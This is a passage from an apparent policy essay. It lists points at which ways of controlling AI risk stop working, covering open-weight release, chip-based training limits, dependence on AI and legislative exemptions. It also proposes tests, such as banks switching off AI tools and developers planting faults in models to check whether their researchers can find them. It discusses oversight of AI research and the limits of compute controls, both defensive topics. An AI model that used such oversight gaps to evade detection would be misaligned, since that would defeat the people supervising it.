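| Keeping an ability out of general circulation | Testers find the ability in a model that anyone can download |
| Limiting training through chips | A group without a large, traceable cluster trains a model with the dangerous ability |
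| Going back to human work | Employers cannot find enough people who can do or check the work without AI |
| Supervising AI research | Staff cannot find a fault that colleagues planted in a model unless other AI systems help them |
| Regulating by law | Legislators agree that a harm is serious, have the power to act, and repeatedly exempt the firms responsible |

One of these windows has already closed for AI-generated sexual images of children. Offenders make them with open-weight image generators, which no government can recall. Governments can still prosecute the offenders and the sites that distribute the images.

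Other windows can be tested before an emergency. A bank could switch off its AI tools for a day each year, record which services fail, and see whether its dependence is growing. A developer could plant faults in its own models and measure how long its researchers take to find them. Training methods that need fewer chips are harder to detect in advance, because a laboratory can keep a discovery secret and a small cluster looks like any other group of computers. By the time somebody demonstrates a dangerous model trained on a few hundred chips, limits on large data centres can no longer prevent others from doing the same.
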